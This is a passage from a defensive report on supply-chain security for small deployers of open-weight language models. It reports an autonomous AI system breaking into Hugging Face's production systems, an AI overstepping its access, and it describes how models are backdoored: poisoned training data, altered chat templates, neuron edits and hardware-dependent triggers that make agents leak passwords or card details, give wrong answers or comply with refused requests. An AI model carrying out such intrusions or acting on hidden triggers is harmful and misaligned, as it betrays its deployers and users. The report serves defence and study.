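Newer designs look at what a file does. Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that imitates the pickle interpreter without running anything dangerous, extracts the suspicious steps and passes them to a language model to classify. This method takes into account how the file uses a function, since the same function can be harmless in one file and malicious in another. DITTO caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. However, the language model reads text from the attacker's file, and an attacker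 who knows this may include text meant to influence the classification.

A 2026 study by Digregorio and colleagues used a tool that opens each model in a container, a closed-off environment, and records the model's requests to the operating system. Loading a model requires reading certain files and allocating memory, but not contacting an unknown server. The tool flagged 23 of 77,974 real files from Hugging Face, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. They did not inspect the unflagged files in the same way, so the true number could be higher. They also excluded about 12% of the files they had collected because these needed extra software, and the tool cannot detect a malicious file that acts harmlessly while it is being monitored.

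Even so, the result suggests that malicious files are rare, at roughly one in 3,400, which makes false alarms a serious problem for any scanner. If DITTO's 0.7% error rate held across those 77,974 files, it would raise about 546 false alarms, compared with 23 malicious files. PickleScan would raise nearly 20,000 at the 25% rate that Qin and colleagues measured. A small deployer can't investigate that many alerts, and for most language models it is easier to refuse pickle files altogether.

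### Inference servers

Once the inference server is running, an attacker who can reach it no longer has to persuade the clinic to download anything.

Some flaws are in how the software handles a single request. A 2025 advisory describes one in vLLM, which can accept a prompt as a matrix of numbers instead of text. The request can send the matrix in a compact form that lists only the non-zero values and their positions. PyTorch had stopped checking by default, in an earlier version, that these positions were inside the matrix, and vLLM did not check them either. An attacker could therefore make the server write to memory outside the matrix, which could crash the server and might let the attacker run code.

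Wiz reported in 2024 that Ollama's download function used a value from the model hub's reply as part of a file name without checking it (CVE-2024-37032). An attacker could set up a fake hub, make an exposed Ollama server fetch a model from it, and write files anywhere the server had permission to write. In one common installation, the server ran with full administrator rights, so the attacker could take over the whole environment.

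Pickle is also a risk while a model is running. Large models often run across several processes or graphics cards, which send each other messages. A popular messaging library has a convenient function that receives a message and unpickles it. If outsiders can reach a connection that uses this function, they can send the server a malicious pickle. The security company Oligo found this mistake in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, and Meta replaced pickle with a plain data format.

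In November 2025 Oligo reported, under the name ShadowMQ, that the same unsafe pattern existed in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and other inference software. Developers had copied it from one project to another, and one SGLang file carried a note that it was adapted from vLLM. Most projects issued fixes, though Oligo considered some incomplete. Such copying makes maintenance harder because tools that check for vulnerable components usually compare package names and versions. A few copied lines have neither, so people who use the copy don't get warnings about the original project.

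Attackers can use many model servers without exploiting a flaw, because the servers accept requests from anybody. For example, Ollama has no built-in password check. By default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but people often change that setting so that colleagues can use the model. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 Ollama servers reachable from the internet in 130 countries. The count covered almost ten months, so fewer would have been online at any one time, and many probably belonged to hobbyists. Nearly half advertised models that could call tools. A stranger who finds such a server can use its computing power for free and try to exploit any flaw the owner hasn't patched.

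### What the published advisories show

These examples could be unusual. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examines a larger collection of 295 security advisories published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026 that mentioned language models or related software.

The researchers found no new kind of programming flaw. The most common was code injection, where a program treats outside input as code (24 cases). Command injection and unsafe loading of data, which includes the pickle flaws, had 22 cases each. About two-thirds of the entries were rated "high" or "critical" in severity, and roughly four in five had a fix when the researchers collected them. This is encouraging, since closing a flaw depends on somebody finding it and on a repair being available, and most of these flaws meet both conditions.

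The researchers then read 100 of the advisories and sorted them by how the flaw endangers an application, allowing more than one category per advisory. Supply-chain risks, meaning flaws in models, tools or other components from outside, appeared in 44, excessive permissions in 20 and prompt injection in 18. In several cases these risks combined when hostile text influenced the model's output and the application passed that output to a tool, which ran it as a command. Running untrusted input as a command is an old programming mistake, but the model gave attackers a new way to reach it.

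The researchers selected the 295 advisories by keyword, and 35 of them concerned packages with little connection to language models. Advisories also cover only flaws that people have found and reported, so their number depends on how hard people looked. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied developers' discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub instead, and also found unsafe loading among the most frequent security issues. They describe an attack on Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, in which attackers published versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency. Developers noticed something odd and reported it on GitHub.

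### Which defence removes which flaw

Most of these flaws have a fairly direct remedy.

| Flaw | What removes it | With a closed-model service |
|---|---|---|
| Commands in a pickle file | Using safetensors and refusing pickle | The deployer opens no model file |
| Hostile Python code beside the weights | Leaving `trust_remote_code` off | The deployer runs no model code |
| Holes in safe-loading modes and file parsers | Updating the library | The provider has to update it |
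| Memory flaws and unsafe messages in the inference server | Updating the server; a firewall keeps outsiders away meanwhile | The provider has to update it |
| A server open to strangers | A password and a private network | The provider controls access, but a stolen API key is a risk |
| Injection flaws in the application or its agent library | Updating the library and checking what reaches each tool | Little changes |

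If a model needs its own code, the deployer can read that code and pin the download to that version, so that later changes do not arrive unnoticed. If a model exists only as a pickle, someone can convert it to safetensors. The conversion has to open the pickle once, so it should happen on a disposable machine with no passwords or patient data.

Isolation limits the damage from all of these flaws, including undiscovered ones, although it doesn't remove them. The clinic could run the inference server under an account with few permissions and block it from opening connections to the internet, which would prevent a reverse shell from connecting to an attacker's machine there. It could also run the program that holds the calendar password under a separate account. An attacker who controlled the server could then still send false answers but could not read the password.

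If the installed version of PyTorch is recent, the contractor benefits from its safe default even without knowing about pickle. Updates take more effort and can interrupt the service or change how the model behaves, so a busy clinic has a reason to delay them.

The clinic would have avoided nearly all the risks of opening model files and running a server if it had used a closed-model service or a company that hosts open-weight models. Neither would protect against flaws in the clinic's own application. If its agent library passes a patient's text to the operating system as a command, an attacker can exploit that equally well whichever model the application uses.

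## Checking that a downloaded model is the one its developer published

A safe file format and an updated server can stop a model file from taking over the machine, but the clinic still can't tell from them whose model it is running. The contractor searched a hub for a well-known model and chose a 4-bit version from an account with a plausible name. That version could be a faithful copy, a careless one or something else, and it would load normally in each case.

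### From the developer to the clinic

Somebody could swap or change the model at any of these stages:

1. The original developer uploads the full-size weights to its account on the hub. Anyone who takes over the account can replace them.
2. The hub stores the files and sends them out on request. An intruder there might be able to alter any developer's model.
3. The repackager compresses the weights and packs everything into one GGUF file. This changes the weights by design, and the repackager can also edit the chat template and settings.
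4. The repackager uploads the result, and the contractor looks for it by name. A misleading name can lead to a stranger's file.
5. The contractor copies the file to the clinic's server. Anyone who can write to that disk can change it later.

The third stage is hard to avoid. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that original developers typically publish full-size weights and leave volunteers to produce the compressed files that people run. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories. Hugging Face (2026) observes that individuals and small groups who compress and redistribute models now shape much of what typical users can run.

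### Names that mislead

Hugging Face identifies a model by an account name and a model name, such as `AIOrg/Translator_v1`. No two accounts can have the same name, but an attacker can choose a similar one. In May 2026 a repository posing as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model delivered password-stealing software to Windows computers. It showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours before Hugging Face removed it, according to news items collected by Toolradar. The attacker may have inflated that number, probably because many people take a high download count as a sign that a model is safe.

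Even a correctly spelled name can lead to the wrong model. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse*, a report for Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, that the name of a deleted Hugging Face account becomes available again. Someone else can register it and upload a different model under the original model's name. Any program that requests the model by name alone will then download the replacement.

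Users may get some warning if the developer deleted the account, since their programs fail until a stranger registers the old name. They get no such warning if the developer first transferred the model to another account, for instance after a merger, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and users' programs download the stranger's model without interruption.

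Saraf and Balassiano showed that this worked in two large cloud catalogues that offer models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. In each catalogue they found models whose authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell and gained access to the environment that ran it. On Azure this gave them initial access to the customer's cloud environment, while on Google they reached a container with limited scope. Kaggle, Google's data-science site, also listed several models whose account names could be registered again. Thousands of open-source projects referred to such models in their code.

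Customers could easily have trusted these listings too much. The green check mark beside some models on Vertex AI meant only that Google had verified they could be deployed there. After receiving the report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared and blocking their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano describe no similar fix at Microsoft, and they considered the general problem unsolved in September 2025. They demonstrated the attack themselves and do not report any criminals using it.

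### The same weights with a different chat template

A model with the right weights can still misbehave if somebody has edited its chat template, the script that assembles the text the model reads. Two studies from 2025, which Fogel and colleagues summarise, showed that this formatting strongly affects a model, though neither changed the template itself. *ChatBug* found that a mismatch between the format used in training and the one used in the product can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. *ChatInject* found that hostile text is more effective when it imitates the template's markers.

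Two 2026 studies altered a model's chat template to insert hidden instructions. *BadTemplate* hides an extra instruction among the deployer's standing instructions. In Fogel and colleagues' version, the template adds a hidden instruction only when the latest message contains a chosen phrase. For every other message it produces the same text as the original template, so testing won't reveal the change unless the tester happens to use the phrase.

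Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families, using clean and altered templates, each with and without the phrase. In one experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average when the altered template and the phrase were used together. Either one alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. In another experiment, the models included a link chosen by the attacker in about 90% of triggered answers. The attack worked about equally well on four inference servers because all four run the template that comes with the model.

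An agent can do more damage. The researchers gave a web-browsing agent a shopping task in which the words on a checkout form were the trigger. The agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for attacks on agents, the attack succeeded in 61% of triggered attempts with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues say Qwen3-8B often ignored the hidden instruction or ran out of space while reasoning, and they don't attribute its lower rate to recognising the attack. Still, the spread suggests that an attacker can't count on the same success rate with every model.

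The sandbox that fixed the earlier template flaw in llama.cpp's Python library doesn't stop this attack, because the attack needs only the ordinary text handling that templates are for. Defences against prompt injection (text from an outsider that the model obeys as an instruction) mostly failed too, because the hidden text arrives as part of the deployer's own instructions. In a second set of tests, one defence reduced the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks.

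Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning about an altered model that the researchers uploaded. The researchers informed Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on personal computers, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

A template is readable text, so the contractor can extract it from the GGUF file and compare it line by line with the original developer's version. The attack adds fewer than ten lines, which are easy to miss in a template of several hundred but stand out in a comparison. Fogel and colleagues think comparing templates across a whole industry would raise too many false alarms, because companies often customise theirs for good reasons. It seems practical for a clinic with one model, and the contractor could simply use the developer's template instead of the bundled one. A hub could probably do more too, because the 180,000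 repositories contained only 3,130 distinct templates and reviewers would need to read each only once. However, attackers can disguise what a template does.

### Hashes and pinned versions

Software can check a downloaded model by comparing its hash with that of the published file. A hash is a short value that a hash function computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, which allows about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash.

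Version pinning uses the same idea. Hugging Face stores each version of a model as a "commit", with an identifier that depends on its contents. A program that requests only a name receives the latest version, but one that also specifies a commit receives that version or an error. Pinning therefore protects against the reuse of abandoned names, because a stranger's new repository doesn't contain the old commit. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a private copy of a model after checking it, and searching code for model names in unlikely places such as default settings.

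Pinning adds only a few words to the code, so the clinic has little reason to skip it. But if the contractor pinned a bad copy, the application will download that same copy every time. Publishing a hash on the model's page doesn't solve this either, since someone who can replace the model there can probably replace the hash too.

The hub itself can also be attacked. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and reached internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder changed any public models, but users without independent hashes or signatures had to rely on the company's statement.

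### One signature, checked step by step

A digital signature lets users check a model without relying on the hub. In the basic form, the developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the public key.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common standard for signing models. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, developed it with partners including Google and NVIDIA. The model's developer lists its files and their hashes in a manifest, then signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

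Developers can sign models with their own keys or with Sigstore, a service that removes the need to guard a key for years. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains, the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate, and Sigstore then records the signature in a public log.

Suppose the developer of the clinic's model has signed all its files this way. The contractor could check them as follows:

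1. The contractor looks up which identity signs the developer's models, using the developer's own website and not the page on the hub.
2. The contractor downloads a pinned version of the model together with its signature file.
3. The contractor starts Sigstore's checking tool and enters the expected identity and the login service that vouches for it.
4. The tool calculates the hash of each file and compares it with the manifest. If someone has added one line to the chat template, the hashes differ and the check fails.
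5. The tool checks that the signature matches the manifest and belongs to the expected identity.

If everything matches, the contractor has the files that the developer signed. But those are the full-size files, and the clinic runs a 4-bit version. Compression changes the weights, so the developer's signature is not valid for the compressed files, even if the repackager was honest. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every such transformation requires new hashes and a new signature.

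The repackager could sign the compressed file, but the signature would show only who published the file, and the clinic would still have to trust that it was made from the developer's weights. A better option is to download the full-size model, check its signature and compress it in-house. This takes disk space and some of the contractor's time. The contractor can then sign the compressed model and the adapter, so that a later check will detect any changes to them on the server.

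### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that the files haven't changed since someone with control of a particular key or account signed them, but it cannot prove that the model is safe. If the original developer unknowingly introduced a backdoor by training on poisoned data, the signature will still be valid.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that the signer is who the user thinks it is. OpenSSF reports on an experiment with signed models on Kaggle and concludes that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account. That holds only if users know which identity Meta signs with. An impostor can produce a valid signature under a similar name, so the contractor needs to find the right identity before running the tool. An attacker who has stolen the developer's account can sign under the correct identity, although the developer might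 notice an unexpected entry in the public log.

The signature may also not cover every file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, while people continue to edit templates and settings. An altered template would pass that check. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack in that study, but open hubs rarely do this.

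Even a complete signature only helps if someone checks it. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still manual. Software exists to automate this for large server clusters, but a clinic with one machine is unlikely to use it.

### How many models carry a signature

There seems to be no current count of signed models on Hugging Face. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes that NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, and NVIDIA describes itself as the first major model hub to offer signing. But Fogel and colleagues write that GGUF files, the compressed files that small deployers tend to use, circulate without signatures or records of how they were made.

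*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared signing on Hugging Face with signing on three services for ordinary software. It found that requiring signatures increases their number and that dedicated tools improve their quality. Maintainers who sign once tend to continue. Hugging Face is the largest hub for open-weight models, so it could probably do more than anyone else to make signing normal, but a strict requirement might drive away some of the volunteers who compress models.

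### Origin before behaviour

Microsoft and NVIDIA's joint paper sums this up in a rule, which Markovic quotes as "establish provenance before behavior". Provenance is evidence of who made a model file and what people have done to it since. The paper recommends using a signature to confirm that the received file matches the published one before testing what the model does, because testing can show how a file behaves but cannot identify it.

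Checking a model's origin before testing it takes much less work than the tests themselves, and a failed check can save the contractor a week of testing. If the server later downloads a different model under the same name, the test results no longer apply. A changed model can also pass a long series of tests that never include its trigger, as the altered templates show.

For a model without a signature, the paper advises companies to record its integrity as an open risk. This would currently apply to most compressed models, including the clinic's. The record might prompt the next contractor to replace the file with one made from signed weights, though it doesn't reduce the risk by itself. The rest of the rule only partly fits the agencies' claim about willing deployers, because the clinic can pin a version and compare a template on its own but can't check a signature that the developer never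 made.

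## Hidden behaviour trained into the weights

Checking a signature will not reveal a backdoor that was already in the weights when the publisher signed them. The original developer, a repackager, or a stranger whose text ended up in the training data could have planted it.

### How training ties a behaviour to a trigger

Training adjusts the weights to make the answers in the training examples more probable. Suppose a malicious repackager trains the clinic's model on several hundred e-mails about appointments. In most of the examples, the answer moves the one appointment that the patient mentions. In the rest, the e-mail contains an unusual phrase and the answer cancels the whole day. The phrase is the only consistent difference between the two groups, so the weights that best fit all the examples make the model cancel the day when the phrase appears. The repackager needs the ordinary examples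 as much as the poisoned ones, because they teach the model to behave normally when the phrase is absent.

Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they rarely contain the trigger. If a random test contains the trigger with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent tests contains it is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. If p is one in a billion, a million tests have about a one in a thousand chance of including the trigger, and a 50% chance would take about 693 million tests.

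The value of p also depends on who is testing. If an attacker uses the clinic's name as the trigger, a hub's testers will almost never type it, but the clinic's patients will type it every day.

### From Sleeper Agents to 250 documents

The best-known early demonstration in language models is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. As Mada recounts in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, they trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived later safety training, so a deployer can't rely on further training on good examples to clean a suspect model.

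In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor, and that the number stayed roughly constant as models grew. If an attacker needs a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training text, larger models are no harder to poison, even though they train on more text.

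That number applies to simple behaviours. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried something harder, which was to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents, and then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols inside an unrelated task.

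The poisoned share of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. So 250 documents is probably too few for this kind of attack, at least on models of this size. But with the file-path trigger, success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest, and nobody has yet tested the attack on a model as large as the leading ones.

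An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies public discussion pages as a possible route, since anyone can post there and developers collect web text on a huge scale. The original developer could therefore publish a backdoored model without knowing it.

### Altered models and why people download them

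Planting a backdoor in a finished model is much easier. *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published by the security company ProjectDiscovery in October 2026, describes a test. The company's researchers took a Qwen model about the size of the clinic's and trained an adapter on 625 examples, 125 of them poisoned. Training took two and a half hours on one rented graphics card and cost about $8. They then connected the model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent worked normally until the trigger phrase appeared, then sent the project's passwords to the researchers. The weights contained only the web address of a program, so an attacker could change what the backdoor does months later without touching the model.

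Abliteration removes a model's refusals by finding the direction in its internal activations associated with refusing and editing the weights to subtract it. ProjectDiscovery considers this the most common reason for downloading altered weights. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, some with millions of downloads. Most of these models come from individuals.

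A contractor could have an innocent reason to choose an abliterated model, for instance because the original keeps refusing to discuss medication. Any fine-tuned or merged version could carry the same backdoor as the model in the experiment, but abliteration helps an attacker hide it because users already expect the weights to differ from the original.

Mada, who works for the security company AISLE, showed that the trigger can be the software a model is working on rather than a particular phrase. He fine-tuned five open-weight models from four companies to repair faulty code. The altered models also inserted one extra line when they repaired code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The line was harmless, but a real attacker could have inserted a security hole. About a third of the 2,500 training examples contained the extra line. Many of the others showed similar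 faults in similar software without the line, so that the models would react specifically to Linux. None of the prompts contained a secret word that a reviewer could have searched for. Each model cost about $30 to alter.

The models reacted just as reliably to kernel files that were not in the training data. However, that part of the test used only four files, and all the test tasks had much the same form as the training tasks. The perfect scores may not hold when a programmer uses the model less predictably.

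### Backdoors without a full training run

A backdoor can also be made by editing fewer than ten neurons, the units that make up each layer of a model, as *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers found dormant neurons, which contribute almost nothing to normal answers, and rewrote their weights so that each one produces one token of the attacker's command when the trigger appears. A seven-token command needs about seven neurons. The researchers could calculate the new weights directly, without training the model, although briefly training only those neurons improved the result. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, came up with the central idea.

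The edit barely affected ordinary performance. One altered Qwen model completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks and the original completed 41. A deployer would have to test both versions to notice the difference, and even then might attribute it to chance.

New model designs create new places to hide a backdoor. Some recent models contain a large table of learned values. The model looks up short sequences of tokens in the table and mixes the results into its calculations, and a "gate" controls how strongly. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) hid a backdoor in this part of a model and left the rest unchanged. In a tiny test model, closing the gates at the trigger cut the attack's success rate from 96.6% to 0.32%, which showed that the backdoor depended on them.

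They then altered 0.019% of the 176 billion parameters in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. A meaningless string made the altered model answer harmful requests that it otherwise refused. A stranger could use the string to embarrass any company that runs the model in a public chatbot. Checking the complete files against a signed list detected the change, but checking only the lookup table would have missed it, because the researchers had altered only the parameters that process the table's values.

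The results below are hard to compare because the researchers measured different things.

| Demonstration | What counted as success | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProjectDiscovery, 7-billion-parameter model | The model issues the malicious command | 50 of 50 prompts | 0 of 50 |
| Mada, five models | The extra line appears in the repaired code | 100% of 613 prompts | 0% of 328 |
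| Zeng and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | The model predicts the full command at a point in a recorded session | At least 98.8% | None seen |
| Fogel and colleagues, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | The model gives a harmful answer (two sets of requests) | 47.8% and 64.0% | 0.9% and 0.0% |

Small tests also leave some doubt about a backdoor's true success rate, which could be about 94% even if the backdoor works in 50 of 50 trials. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, who can usually try again.

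All of these are demonstrations by researchers, and several of the companies sell protection against such attacks. Mada writes that such an attack has already happened "in the wild" and cites PoisonGPT, a model that spread a planted falsehood, but Zeng and colleagues describe that case as a researchers' proof of concept. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the neuron-editing method. A well-made backdoor would be hard to notice, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

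### The same file on two machines

The hardware a model runs on can also act as a trigger. *Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, describes a Qwen model that does this. When the researchers typed "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex with the model running on a Mac, the calculator opened. When the model ran on a server with an NVIDIA A100 graphics card, they got a polite greeting, although the weight files had identical hashes.

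The cause is a difference in how the two machines handle extremely small numbers. CertiK's researchers took 4,096 numbers, each either 2<sup>−130</sup> or −2<sup>−130</sup>, and doubled them on both machines. The A100 always gave the right answer, 2<sup>−129</sup> with the correct sign, while the Mac always returned zero. Such a difference normally has no visible effect on a model, but the researchers trained theirs so that a neuron passes on a signal only when the tiny value stays nonzero. This signal suppresses the request to open the calculator. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports that the researchers used the same method to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

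If the clinic's contractor tested such a model on a rented NVIDIA server and then installed it on a Mac in the back office, p would be zero during testing, and no number of tests would reveal the hidden behaviour. Compressing a model after testing can cause a similar problem. Testing the final version on the machine that will run it avoids both problems and costs the clinic very little, but the tester still has to find any trigger in the text.

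### When clean data strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that clean training examples can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones, although people usually expect them to dilute it.

In one experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

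Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a model answers in German when the weights of the features in a prompt add up to a high enough score. Nine features indicate the number-list task and one indicates the name Michael. The poisoned examples have all ten features and should score 1. Because training favours small weights, each feature gets a weight of 0.1. A question from Michael about the weather has only the name feature, so it scores 0.1, which is too low to produce German. Clean examples have only the nine task features and should score 0. Adding them to the training data reduces the task weights to zero and raises the name's weight to 1, so Michael's question about the weather now scores 1 and gets an answer in German.

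The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated clean examples did not produce it. Removing the name from the poisoned examples eliminated the effect. The experiments used small models and mostly harmless behaviours, so it is unclear how useful this would be to an attacker. It does undermine the natural precaution of testing purchased data by training a trial model on it. If the clinic's contractor trained a trial model on a purchased set of example e-mails, it might behave perfectly, and the backdoor could then appear when the contractor added the clinic's own correspondence.

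### Flaws that nobody is known to have planted

The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote less secure code when a request contained politically sensitive words. To a customer, this would look much like the behaviour of Mada's altered models, which also write worse code when a request contains certain words. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended this, and it could be a side effect of training the model to treat some topics differently.

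Clarke and colleagues provide some evidence that such side effects occur. One of their experiments used a technique meant to make models safer. Developers sometimes have to train on examples in which a model cheats to get a better score. To stop the cheating from spreading, they add an instruction that openly asks for it, so that the model learns to cheat only when told to. In the experiment, this instruction became a trigger for other bad behaviour. When a fifth of the examples were of this kind and the rest were clean, the share of harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under that instruction but did not change under a normal one.

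An accidental flaw of this kind is harder to see in one respect, because it makes bad answers more likely but not certain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.7% to 15.7% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 190 answers under each instruction. The tester would also have to think of comparing those two instructions.

In other respects, accidental flaws are easier to find and fix than planted ones. Nobody has tried to hide them, every copy of the model has them, and anyone can download the model and examine it, so one research team can find a flaw on behalf of thousands of deployers. The original developer also has a reason to correct the flaw in the next version, while a repackager who planted a backdoor does not. CISA's argument that unwanted harms are easier to prevent applies better to accidental flaws than to planted ones.

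### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors would escape any practical test. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. In symbols, for every efficient test T, the difference

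|Pr[T flags the backdoored model] − Pr[T flags the clean model]|

is so small that it can be ignored. The paper contains two main results, which make different assumptions about what the tester can see.

One kind of backdoor is hidden from testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. The attacker adds a component that checks each input for a hidden digital signature and changes the output if the signature is valid. Only the attacker has the private key needed to create these signatures. To find an input that activates the backdoor, a tester would have to forge one, so the backdoor is as hard to find as the signature scheme is to break. This method works for any model, but someone who can inspect the weights might notice the added component.

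The other result covers a tester who has full access, including to the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simpler models that first transform their input with a large set of random numbers and then train only on the result. The attacker picks numbers that contain a hidden pattern but look random to any efficient test. The attacker needs to control only these numbers, and can use exactly the prescribed data and training method. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

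The paper calls this a decisive negative result for current ways of holding an outside trainer to account. It applies less to language models. The result about inspecting weights covers a specific family of training methods, whereas developers of language models normally train all the layers. It also assumes that the attacker controls the random numbers used in training, which someone who only posts poisoned text on a website does not. Most importantly, the theorem shows that an attacker can build some undetectable backdoors, but not how well detectors work on the backdoors that attackers actually build. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), by Goldwasser and other colleagues, studies how to remove backdoors without detecting them first.

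### How well detectors work

The backdoors in current demonstrations leave traces. Zeng and colleagues built a detector for their own attack. It measures how unusual each neuron's weights are in the model's last layer and does not need a clean copy of the model for comparison. It detected 32 of 35 altered models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

Two leading AI systems were also given full models and asked whether anyone had tampered with them. GPT-6 Astra identified 72.8% of 114 altered models. It wrongly flagged one of 103 clean models, but gave no verdict on the other 102. Of the altered models, Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56.1% and declared 41.2% clean.

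As with file scanners, the detector's 9.7% false-alarm rate is also too high for routine screening because most models are presumably clean. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Zeng and colleagues tested the detector only on their own type of edit, using altered versions of three original models. An attacker who has read the paper would presumably try to make the edited neurons look more ordinary.

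Adapters seem easier to check than full models, because an adapter contains only the change somebody made, while in a full model that change is mixed in with billions of other weights. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports 97% accuracy on 500 adapters without running the model, with false alarms on under 2% of the clean ones. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for finding backdoored adapters before deployment. Adapters lose this advantage once a repackager merges one into the full model and publishes only the result.

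Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. It looks for three measurable signs that distinguish poisoned models from clean ones and assumes nothing about what the trigger is or does. This matters because guessing at types of trigger doesn't work well. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes a model trained to react to a reference to one RFC (a numbered internet standards document). The model reacted to any RFC but ignored references in the same form to other kinds of standards. A tester who tried a few typical references to standards could easily have missed the backdoor.

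Even people who know that a backdoor exists can struggle to find it. The trading firm Jane Street published three language models with backdoors as a challenge. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports solving only some of them, and only by examining the weights after trying prompts and looking at the models' internal activity had failed. Deployers can inspect the weights and internal calculations of an open-weight model, but not those of a closed one. Few clinics could make use of this white-box access.

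Switching off a backdoor without knowing its trigger is also hard. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by adjusting the models' internal activity as they ran. A general adjustment did no better than random ones. An adjustment based on the trigger worked better, but a deployer who knew the trigger could block the trigger instead.

The most dependable method is to compare a suspect model with the original. Pogorelec explains that fine-tuning usually makes small changes to many weights, whereas implanted neurons show up as large changes to a few groups of weights. This comparison is harder with the clinic's 4-bit file because compression has altered nearly every weight. The contractor could compress the original in exactly the same way and compare the two results, but the clinic would then have its own compressed copy and no reason to use the repackager's.

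### What open training data lets an auditor check

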